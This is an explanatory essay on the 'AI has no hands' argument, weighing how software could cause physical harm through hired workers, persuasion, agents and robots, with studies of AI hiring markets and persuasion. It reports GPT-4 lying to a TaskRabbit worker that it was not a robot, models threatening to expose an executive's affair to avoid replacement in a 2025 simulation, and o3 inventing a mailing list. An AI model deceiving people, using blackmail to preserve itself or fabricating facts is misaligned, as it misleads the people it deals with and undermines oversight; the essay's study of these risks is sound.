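# The "AI has no hands" objection: whether software without a body can cause physical harm, and why misuse by people is on lists of AI threats

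## What the objection says

People who raise the "AI has no hands" objection argue that AI cannot cause a catastrophe because it is only software, and software without a body cannot act in the physical world. Some phrase this as "AI has no body". Critics answer that software acts through people, networks and machines, and much of the dispute is over what AI could do through them.

*Memetic Judo #2*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk, argues against the objection. It opens with a compact version that its author often hears. The imagined speaker is not very worried about strong AI as long as nobody puts it inside robot bodies, because its options for affecting the real world are then "very limited". The speaker adds that nobody can plot a threat on the scale of human extinction from inside the internet, and that such a system would probably not turn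 against people anyway while it depended on them to maintain its servers and power supply.

People make these points in earnest, not only in paraphrases by their opponents. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several columnists replied that this was very unlikely or wrong, and their columns together contain most of the example argument.

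### The basic terms

An AI model is a trained program, in practice a very large file of numbers that any sufficiently powerful computer can run. The model behind a chatbot takes in a question, returns text and stops. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser, a payment account or the means to run code, to take a series of actions towards a goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the same model can pose different risks in these two settings, because autonomy depends on the whole deployment and not on the model alone. They add that a model without tools can still have large effects if people or other programs act on its text.

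A channel of influence is any route by which a system's output changes something outside the computer. Examples include a reader who follows advice, a payment, a network command, and a robot.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means that the system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Misalignment need not lead to loss of control, since operators may notice the fault and shut the system down. The difference between misuse and misalignment matters because the objection, as most people put it, concerns an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, whereas in misuse a person can carry out the physical steps.

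### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI system is software without a body.
2. Without a body it cannot itself change the physical world.
3. Any physical effect must therefore pass through people, or through machines that people control, and people can refuse.
4. Whatever gets past them is too small to be catastrophic.
5. AI needs people to keep its hardware running, so it would not turn on them.

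Few people assert all five, and most of the premises have more than one reading.

Premise 1 is true of only some deployments of AI. A chatbot has no body, but a drone or delivery robot with a model on board does. The speaker in *Memetic Judo #2* allows for this with the words "as long as", so the premise holds only while people keep AI out of robots. Others besides sceptics also consider putting AI into robots an important step. In an essay on the safety of AI in physical machines, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that advanced physical AI poses distinct risks that current technology and regulation do not sufficiently address.

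The meaning of premise 2 depends almost entirely on the word "itself". If the premise means only that a program can't move anything except through a device or a person, it is true, but it proves nothing without premise 3. If it means that a program can have no physical consequences, it is a much stronger claim, and it is false, because a navigation app can cause a driver to take a wrong turn.

Premise 3 claims both that AI's route to physical harm runs through people and that those people can refuse. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a 2026 L.A. Times column, makes the first claim, saying that nothing AI does "happens entirely on its own". Its main evidence is a series of hacking incidents. According to the column, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, because OpenAI had deliberately disabled the guardrails that would have prevented it. Other hacks seem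 to have happened because managers left AI systems running unattended. These incidents support the claim that people are involved somewhere, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that people can refuse, because a manager who isn't watching has no chance to do so.

Premise 4 depends on what counts as "catastrophic". Sienicki and Sienicki set the bar very high and distinguish three outcomes: the death of every human being, a collapse of civilisation with no prospect of recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's long-term course. They stress that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption falls well short of evidence for any of these. The L.A. Times column makes a similar point, citing Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, whose team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and manipulation of the climate as possible routes to extinction. All of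 them required human action, and even then an actor would have to overcome significant constraints, although the team also wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". Premise 4 is a serious position if "catastrophic" means extinction, but if it includes a disaster that kills many thousands of people, the objector needs evidence beyond a study of extinction.

*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion piece in Live Science, gives the fullest statement of premise 5. It argues that AI depends on electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains, so a system that understood the world better than people do might see that wrecking its own industrial support would be self-defeating. The piece claims this only "for the foreseeable future", and the argument assumes that the system has enough foresight to care about its own upkeep. But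 the same writer worries most about "incomplete intelligences", which pursue narrow objectives with access to critical infrastructure and may do harm because they do not know any better. Dependence on people would not deter a system that did not understand that dependence, or a person misusing AI, whose survival does not depend on the servers.

### Stronger and weaker versions

Someone who says that AI has no hands may therefore mean one of several things, and each calls for a different answer.

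The boldest version of the objection is that AI can have no physical effect at all. It needs only premises 1 and 2, with premise 2 in its bold reading. One physical consequence of one chatbot's advice is enough to refute it. None of the columns from September 2026 goes this far. The L.A. Times column ends with an air strike on a primary school in Iran that killed as many as 180 people, and reports that the US military had relied on AI to identify the target. It argues that people made the decision and must answer for it.

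A more careful version grants that AI can have physical effects, but only those that people let through. This version relies on premises 1 to 3, and its weakest assumption is that people will refuse when it matters. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* is close to this position. It accepts that AI might contribute to the end of humanity through autonomous weapons, or by making weapons of mass destruction easier to design, but replies that in both cases "the issue is humans". That may well be right about who is to blame, but it gives no reason to expect less damage, because a person who wants the harm will not refuse to carry it out. So even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, they offer protection only against an AI acting alone, not against people misusing one. Franzen (2026) accepts this in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, where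 he is less worried about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others.

The weakest claim, and the hardest to refute, is that AI may do some harm but will not cause a catastrophe. Someone who holds it can give up premises 1, 2 and 3, accept that AI could use robots, hacked machines and gullible helpers, and rely only on premise 4. Live Science, for example, argues that cyberattacks could disrupt hospitals, banks and energy networks and do extraordinary financial damage without threatening human existence, because large parts of the world remain only loosely connected to frontier AI or even to the internet. To refute this claim, a critic has to show how a harm grows, or why the usual limits on its spread would fail, because examples of small harms are consistent with it.

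Premise 5, that AI would not choose to do terrible damage even if it could, does not depend on the other premises. Anyone who relies on it has changed the subject from what AI can do to what it would want, which requires different evidence.

### Arguments that resemble it

The objection often comes with the claim that people can simply switch AI off. Live Science makes both points together, saying that in most scenarios cutting the power or disconnecting the network stops the machine. But the off switch is a remedy, and it would be just as relevant to a robot. Having no hands also doesn't make software easier to stop, since software, unlike a body, can run as many copies in many places. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the off switch separately and find it useful but incomplete. It can interrupt a component that people already know about, but it leaves open whether anyone has detected the danger,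 whether other copies are still running, who has the authority to act, and whether essential services could continue afterwards. They also note that stopping the source does not undo harm that has already spread.

A second, related objection is that AI has no wishes. The TechCentral.ie column argues that a language model cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind. This argument is about motive, so giving the AI a body would not change it. A factory robot has arms but, on this view, no more of a mind than a chatbot. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* separates the fear of robots from the fear of conscious machines, and answers the objection about wishes with the example of a heat-seeking missile. The missile has a goal in the narrow sense that its behaviour homes in on a target, and it is dangerous even though it has no inner purpose. The same reply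 applies to any system that behaves as if it had a goal. Experiments are needed to show whether current AI systems do this reliably, and with which goals. Misuse does not depend on the answer, because the person misusing the system supplies the motive.

Another view is that real intelligence requires a body. According to a World Economic Forum article (2020), an AI needs a physical body to ground a sense of self, and without a sense of self it cannot properly understand other people. A milder claim, from Live Science, is that a system which knows gravity and weather only from texts, videos and audio has a limited, second-hand understanding of the world. Both claims are about how a mind comes to understand things, whereas the objection is about what a mind could do with that understanding. They are also less reassuring than they seem, because if powerful AI did require a body, developers could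 train it in robots, and it would then have hands.

### From Turing to 2026

Turing (1950), the paper in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed his "imitation game" as a test for thinking machines, contains a remark that looks like an early form of the objection. Near the end, he suggests building a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. The machine could not be taught exactly as a child is, because it would have no legs and "could not be asked to go out and fill the coal scuttle", the bucket that holds coal for a fire. Turing was writing about teaching, not danger, and he thought the handicap was small. The education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He does come close to premise 2 a few paragraphs later, when he observes that the orders a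 machine without limbs can obey are bound to be "of a rather intellectual character", such as doing homework. In 1950 a computer had no internet over which to place an order or unlock a door, so the line between intellectual and physical tasks was easier to draw than it is now.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the objection as "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, built on earlier lists, including Turing's, to catalogue the reasons people give for not worrying about AI. He sorted them into six groups, covering priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous points. This objection is one of thirteen in the technical group. The paper has separate entries for the off switch, the lack of consciousness and the claim that a drive for self-preservation would have to be programmed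 in. It also has one for the claim that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic, which is roughly premise 4.

Yampolskiy replies to the entry on bodies that the argument is common but ignores how connected the modern world is. With simple internet access, he writes, it is easy to affect the world through hired help, digital currencies, connected devices and infrastructure. This is a fair answer to premise 2 in its bold reading, and it names several channels of influence that an objector would have to rule out. He offers no evidence on how often people or security measures would block those channels, or on how much damage could pass through them. Yampolskiy is also a partisan in the dispute. He likens dismissal of AI risk to climate denial and sets aside some arguments as too weak to describe, including Maciej Cegłowski's argument from Einstein's cat, which closely resembles the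 objection. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey under the same main title, distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the dangers altogether, from sceptics, who accept that AI can do harm but doubt the extent, and this distinction fits the versions above fairly well.

Later critics have tended to attribute the objection to a lack of imagination. *Memetic Judo #2* does so, as does *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That explanation fits people who have never considered that a program can send an email or hire a courier, but not RAND's researchers, who imagined three catastrophes in some detail and still found large obstacles to each.

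By October 2026 at least one reply was more guarded. Sienicki and Sienicki include "AI Has No Body" among the objections they answer, and describe a body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite ReAct and Toolformer, two methods that let language models use software tools, but warn that neither shows that a model can act with unrestricted autonomy or reliably operate critical infrastructure. They say a robotic body can widen a system's options, but the physical consequences of any deployment depend on which actions its interfaces permit and how tightly people constrain them.

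## Whether acting in the world requires a body

According to premise 2, software without a body cannot itself change the physical world. Whether this is true depends on what counts as changing something. Suppose a farm gate is open. A woman may close it herself, pay a neighbour to close it, or mention to the neighbour that it is open, after which he decides to close it. The gate ends up closed in all three cases, but she moves it only in the first. When she pays the neighbour, she causes him to move it, and when she mentions the gate, she contributes to his decision to move it.

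On the modest reading, premise 2 denies only that software can move things itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through machines, makes the same distinction. A physical agent acts through a body and adjusts to the physical results. A digital agent's immediate actions are digital, though they can have physical consequences if an external system acts on them. This distinction is still a little blurred. We say that a crane operator lifts a steel beam, even though the operator uses levers and motors to do it, so it is unclear whether to call a program that works the same crane over a network a physical or a digital agent.

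It matters little whether the person who causes a harm also physically carries it out. A man who hires a killer is as dangerous to the victim as the killer is, provided the killer goes through with it. The importance of an instruction depends on how reliably it leads to the harm and whether the harm would have happened anyway. Telling a neighbour about an open gate may contribute little to what he does next, since he might have noticed the gate himself or ignored the remark. But an engineer who gives a builder the wrong load for a floor can cause it to collapse without ever touching the building.

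People have a strong habit of looking for whoever carried out an act, though, and this may explain some of the objection's appeal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in the UK and US short stories about the hacking of bank accounts and asked them to rate each party's causal role from 0 to 100. When an AI told a person to make money by hacking accounts and the person did it, participants gave the person about 83 and the AI about 57. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, the ratings were about 92 and 25. Participants also rated the person higher, by 82 to 62, when the person ordered an AI to hack, so they were not simply favouring whoever acted last. They rated the AI above the person only when the AI had chosen the criminal method itself.

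Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the loss would have been without each party. Where the AI had ordered the hacking, the answers for the AI and the person did not differ significantly. So participants held the person more responsible even though they thought the theft depended about equally on both. The stories involved money, not physical injury, but the results suggest why "a human did it" can sound like a reason not to worry about the AI, even though it is mainly a judgement about responsibility.

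### The dictator, the prisoner and the remote worker

Critics of premise 2 point to people who do a great deal without using their own strength. *Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with the shortest version of this argument, which is that if an AI could not significantly change the world without a body, neither could a dictator, who cannot invade a country on his own. The comparison shows that the physical strength of the person giving orders does not limit the harm those orders can cause. But it takes for granted the hardest part, which is getting people to obey. A dictator already has an army, a police force and a civil service that obey him, while a newly built AI system has none of these.

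The dictator's position also gives premise 3 some support. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which warns that small groups could use AI to seize power, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could remove that limit by replacing those people with systems loyal to one person. In this scenario a human rules and the AI carries out the ruler's orders, so it is more a reason to fear misuse than an answer to someone who doubts that an AI could act alone.

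*If Anyone Builds It* compares an AI to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. This comparison is closer, because a prisoner also has little to work with except messages. Confinement does not prevent harm if the messages get out and people act on them. However, the boss built his organisation before his arrest. His associates have known him for years, expect a share of the money, and fear what other members will do to them if they refuse. Other prisoners can send letters too, but very few run anything from their cells. An AI without a following would have to build one through messages alone. That may be easier than it sounds, since many users demanded GPT-4o's return when OpenAI withdrew it. But asking a company to restore a product is very different from committing crimes for an AI.

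A remote worker is the best comparison, because remote workers can get people to act without being famous or feared. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, an AI that can use the internet directly can do anything that a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. An employee whom colleagues have never met can order goods, hire contractors and instruct on-site staff, relying only on ordinary commercial trust.

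That trust rests on things an AI may lack, such as a legal name, a bank account, a work history and an employer who vouches for the worker. A court can also punish a person if a deal goes wrong, and a remote worker can turn up if a bank insists on seeing someone. But people may give much of the same trust to an agent that a company deploys, since it writes from the company's address and spends the company's money. The word "anything" also assumes that the AI is as skilled as the worker, which has to be established for each system and task.

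All three comparisons show that someone can cause large-scale harm without using their own hands, but they don't explain how an AI would gain followers, money or trust.

### Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the best case for the other side in an October 2016 talk, published as *Superintelligence* on his website, Idle Words. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* retold the argument with approval in June 2026.

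Cegłowski imagined Stephen Hawking, a brilliant physicist who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to tempt it, but if the cat did not want to go in, his far greater intelligence would not help him. Cegłowski expected people to call the choice of a disabled man unfair. He replied that an AI would start out in the same position, because it would be running on a server and could get its way only by talking to people. He added that if it were far enough ahead of people in intelligence, it might understand them no better than they understand cats.

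Cegłowski then gave an example that doesn't involve a disability. Einstein, whom he described as burly, could grab the cat, but that would be brute force rather than intelligence, and the cat might do well in the fight. He added that groups with weapons can fail too. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers went after emus with machine guns mounted on trucks, and the birds scattered and got away. These examples make his argument broader than the "no hands" objection. If he is right, giving an AI a body would not help it much either, because intelligence does not easily turn into power.

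In January 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The response to the Hawking example is that an internet connection is enough to act in a modern economy. Nobody needs a body to trade shares, open an email account, hire freelancers, make a phone call or rent computing power, and an AI that needed to move a cat could hire someone on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. On the Einstein example, the response argues that people are easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail through text or speech alone, because people cooperate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. On the emus, it argues that they won only a single round and that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, for example,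 and now use traps, poison and birth control.

The TaskRabbit answer works against the Hawking example as an argument about bodies, since Hawking would have asked someone to put the cat in the carrier. It gives less support to the idea that intelligence brings power, because anyone who can pay can hire a helper. Intelligence would make a difference in harder tasks, such as earning the money or persuading someone reluctant, but the reply doesn't measure how much. The main disagreement between its author and Cegłowski is whether more computational ability leads to more power, other things being equal. The author names this belief as one of five whose loss would make him more sympathetic to Cegłowski.

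The exchange does settle the narrower point that intelligence gives power only where it has a way to get a response. The cat does not respond to arguments, but the person from TaskRabbit responds to an offer of money.

Information theory has a measure of an agent's influence on its surroundings, called empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next. It is written E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where s is the present state, A the action, S′ the later state and I the mutual information between A and S′. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the available actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, whose empowerment is zero. If one of the 100 leads to a different state, the agent has two distinct options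 and its empowerment rises to log 2, or about 0.69 in natural units.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied a version of the measure to language models. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, move around a five-by-five grid. When immovable boxes confined it to two squares, its empowerment was very low. The same model scored higher when there was an open route between the boxes, and higher still when it could push them. The score also depended on the model's ability, because the measure reflected the choices the model actually made. In more complex puzzles, the agents achieved a smaller share of the influence theoretically available to them.

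The measure is a limited guide to danger because it counts how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of how much anyone cares about them. A program that can arrange boxes in a thousand ways would score higher than one that controls only the switch for a hospital's power supply.

### A civilisation to work through

Cegłowski also draws on *Gilligan's Island*, a television comedy about castaways who cannot build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make chips again. Cegłowski concludes that intelligence is spread across a civilisation and is not a property of single minds. MIRI replied that software can be copied, so a rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins who share everything they learn. Copying addresses the shortage of minds but would not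 supply a chip factory.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar concession in his *Superintelligence FAQ*, also from 2016. He wrote that intelligence has given humans near-total control over lions, but that a single human among a pack of lions, with no materials for building anything, would be torn to pieces. He argued that a superintelligence, though only one program in a supercomputer, would, unlike that human, have all of human civilisation and technology to manipulate by social or technological means.

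Alexander and Cegłowski therefore agree that a mind cut off from everything is weak, but they disagree about whether an AI would be cut off. Alexander has the stronger argument, because people build AI in order to use it. He imagines a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. It might be safe but would be useless. If the experts asked it for a cancer cure and gave the result to millions of patients, they would give it a way to influence the outside world.

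Alexander's examples of what an AI could do through such channels are less convincing. For social influence, he cites Hitler, who used oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent. For technological influence, he cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to a cryptography forum, kept a store of the new currency and became a multibillionaire. He calls the two men lower bounds on what a superintelligent persuader or programmer could do.

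Two famous successes cannot establish a lower bound, because that would require anyone with at least as much skill to achieve at least as much. People remember Hitler and Nakamoto because they succeeded, and forget the gifted speakers who never found an audience and the clever designs that other forum users ignored. Hitler's success also depended heavily on circumstances. He was already a powerful orator in 1923, when his attempted coup failed and he went to prison. Ten years later he led a mass party, the economy was in a depression, and conservative politicians were willing to make him chancellor. Cegłowski's anecdotes are no more representative, including the one about a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*.

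Alexander's examples prove that words and code can lead to great power, but they don't show how often an attempt would succeed. An AI that could make thousands of attempts with little effort could do well even with a low success rate, unless the early failures made people more cautious.

### One model in two settings

Sienicki and Sienicki write a system's effective power as F(c, a, r, d, k; η), where c stands for its cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination with other systems and people, and η for the surrounding environment, including institutions and controls. They do not specify the function F or put numbers on the factors, so the expression cannot be used to calculate how much more powerful one system is than another. More of a factor does not always mean more risk, because resources and coordination can also strengthen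 oversight. The expression lists what may turn intelligence into influence, and it has no separate factor for a body because a robot would count as a resource.

The table applies the checklist to one model, first in a chat window and then as an agent with an email account and a budget.

| Factor | Chat window | Agent with email and a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The same model | The same model |
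| Autonomy | Answers when the user writes, then stops | Sends messages, reads the replies and carries on |
| Resources | Whatever the user chooses to do with the text | An email account, the budget and what it can buy |
| Authority | None; the user decides | Permission to write and spend in the owner's name |
| Coordination | One user per conversation, perhaps millions of conversations | Several people at once, each doing part of a job |
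| Environment | The user's judgement and the provider's safeguards | Spending limits, approval rules, banks' checks and the recipients' judgement |

If a user asks for help getting a cat to the vet, a chatbot can explain how to coax the cat into its carrier, and the user may or may not follow the advice. An AI agent can email a pet taxi, agree a time and pay the fare. Neither touches the cat, but the agent causes the trip, while the chatbot at most contributes to it.

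The two settings differ most in who can refuse and what that person knows. The chatbot's user sees the whole plan before anything happens, while the taxi driver sees only a routine booking. The owner may see nothing until the bill arrives, unless each payment needs approval. Approval gives limited protection if it becomes routine. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that reviewers need enough information, competence and time, and must be able to say no in practice. Written permissions may not reflect what a system can do, since it can have more technical access than its owner meant to grant, or can influence the person who holds the authority.

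In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate an agent's efficacy, meaning its causal impact on its environment, from 0 to 5. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, gets a 2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control gets a 3. The two models also differ in ability, so tools may not account for the whole difference. On the same scale, an agent that can act on the physical world directly scores one level higher than an agent with the same degree of control that must work through people. An agent with limited control of physical things scores 3, as does one with intermediate control that works only through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these ratings as heuristics, but on their scale an agent can have influence without a body, and having one increases that influence.

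A chatbot that gives millions of people the same bad advice may do more damage than an agent with an email account and fifty dollars to spend, and the error can spread without anyone coordinating it. But the email account and the budget make a large difference when a system is persistently pursuing a single project. How much they help depends on how many recipients of the agent's messages do what it asks.

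## People who carry out what an AI asks

Premise 3 relies on people to refuse, but someone who sees only a routine errand, like the driver of the pet taxi, has no reason to refuse. How much protection people offer therefore depends on why they help and what they know at the time.

### Why people comply

*Memetic Judo #2* sorts an AI's possible helpers into four groups: people who do not know they are working for an AI, people who think it is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm anyway. The last group is a case of misuse. The first two each combine two different cases. The first includes both a courier who has been told nothing false and a clerk who pays an invoice because he thinks his manager sent it. The second includes both someone who accepts one argument and a devoted follower. Splitting these two groups and leaving out misuse gives five kinds of human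 intermediary.

| Intermediary | Why they comply | What would make them refuse or report |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and unaware | They want the fee, and the task looks ordinary | The task looks illegal, dangerous or strangely well paid. They will report it only if they connect it with some harm |
| Deceived | They believe a false account of who is asking, or why | They check the story with someone else. Once they see through it, they have good reason to report |
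| Persuaded | They accept the case for doing it | They hear the other side, or have time to think. They may report a later request that goes too far |
| Coerced | They fear what will happen if they refuse | The threat looks empty, or the police or an employer can protect them |
| Sympathetic | They want the AI to succeed | They find out that it misled them, or that people they care about would suffer. They are probably the least likely to report |

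A worker who knows that the employer is an AI still belongs in the first row if they don't know what the errand is for. People in regular jobs can also be unaware. A reader discussing an essay in the newsletter Understanding AI observed that staff at a highly automated warehouse follow a machine's instructions on what to pick and pack. If an AI took control of that machine, they would have little reason to notice.

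A system can mislead people without trying to. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The incident shows that many people will act on a false notice, but it is weak evidence that an AI could direct a crowd towards a purpose.

There is little evidence on coercion. In a simulation that Anthropic ran in 2025, models from several developers threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The executive was fictional, so the experiment could not show whether a real person would give in. Evidence on sympathy is mostly limited to the protests over GPT-4o. There is much more evidence about people who work for money and people whom an AI has persuaded.

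### The worker and the CAPTCHA

The best-known case of an AI hiring someone comes from tests that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The case involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) gave the version most people heard, in which the model could not solve the puzzle, so it messaged a freelancer on TaskRabbit, denied being a robot, claimed to have a vision impairment, and got the answer.

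The log in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows much more human help. The researchers told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account for it with a puzzle-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. It had no working web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and was fairly forgiving when its commands were ambiguous. When the model got stuck and planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that line with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

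The worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle before the model made up the vision impairment. When a second puzzle arrived, he asked, with a laugh, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was, and gave him the false excuse. He sent the second answer, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model returned to the website, and the researcher ended the test.

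An ordinary fee, not the lie, recruited the worker, and he did most of the job as a paid and unaware helper before the model lied to him. The model wrote a workable job advertisement and invented an excuse without being told to lie, but the idea of looking for a human helper came from its assignment. ARC Evals explained that it allowed this help to explore abilities just beyond the models of the time, and that it used a stricter method in its later report.

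The worker's question bears most directly on premise 3. He suspected the truth, asked about it, accepted a poor excuse and carried on. He also had little reason to refuse, since solving a puzzle for a robot would not have seemed dangerous to him.

### Agents that organise and hire

By 2025, agents could manage longer projects with less help of this kind. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes an event that agents organised in the AI Village, a project that gives them their own computers, internet access and a group chat open to visitors. The agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They made slides, a sign-up form and a website, promoted the event on Twitter and found a volunteer to host it. On 18 June 2025, 23 people gathered in a San Francisco park, heard the story and voted on how it should continue.

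The AI agents had also wasted a lot of time. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues. OpenAI's o3 invented a budget and then a mailing list of 93 people. The team spent four days looking for the list, even though several humans told them it had never existed. Staff eventually asked the agents to give up on a venue and pick a park. A visitor to the chat offered to make a phone call the agents could not make, and the staff supplied someone to stream the event.

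A year later, newer models had more help, including an experienced human organiser for a week and $1,000 she could spend at their request, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). She signed the rental agreement and did the shopping. More than 70 people said they would come and 15 did, though these details come from an AI-written summary that warns of possible inaccuracies. If the figures are right, most of the people who agreed to something as easy as attending a party did not show up. Any plan that depends on promises from strangers would face the same problem.

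Both events show that AI agents can bring people to a place. Those who came knew that agents had organised the events, and for many that was presumably the attraction. It's hard to infer from their attendance how they would respond to an unpleasant or suspicious request.

In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, with people from the company Andon Labs to restock it. Customers bought real goods, and the shop lost money. The people who restocked it were partners in the experiment and had agreed in advance to do what the model asked, so their cooperation is weak evidence that other people would do the same.

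RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, is the closest thing to an open market where AI agents can hire people for physical and online tasks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's own count. In its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, the company says it is already working on live deployments, including an "AI-managed laundromat", but it gives no results.

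Independent counts are lower. On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 publicly visible listings. They traced 99 to channels built for software, which suggests automation but doesn't prove that an autonomous agent was involved, since people can use those channels too. Only 37 listings were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker in any of the available places. The site's homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", its word for paid tasks, but that figure probably counted places for workers, since the 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 of them.

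Three months later, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reported similar results. It examined 981 listings, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a rival market; another rival had none. Removing promotional posts and the like left 779 real tasks. The platforms' data labelled the requester as human for 676 of these tasks and as an agent or bot for 72, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the tasks. About half of the tasks (48.5%) required physical action, but neither study could observe whether people did the work.

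Reports of individual jobs are mixed. Semafor's *ai agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. If the report is accurate, the agent got a physical result by hiring a person. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who offered his services for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself, including one that offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He earned nothing in two days.

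The market has plenty of willing workers but is short of genuine work. The 303 listings in February had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each, for tasks that paid a median of $25 per worker. Applicants had almost no way to find out who was hiring them. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 from the software channels.

Some of these people were applying for tasks they perhaps should have refused. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings that involved account fraud, impersonation and other abuse, and wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 listings with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same listings by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Even so, a marketplace is better placed than its workers to raise an alarm, because it can see everything a requester has posted and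 each worker sees only one errand. People were doing shady tasks for strangers long before an AI could request them. Two earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that roughly 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace with human clients, involved abuse of this general kind.

### Out-persuading the professionals

An AI could pay people to do tasks that look harmless. To get them to do something they would rather not do, it would have to change their minds, and there is now good evidence that AI systems are better at this than most people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 participants who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

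In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders were 132 ordinary members of the public, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The better groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI moved opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than the ordinary participants did, 5.6 more than the tournament winners, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the same AI, it still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

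The AI's persuasive advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages as short as a debater's and send them as slowly. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that the advantage comes more from the quantity of information than from insight into people.

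In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or to an AI that discussed something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

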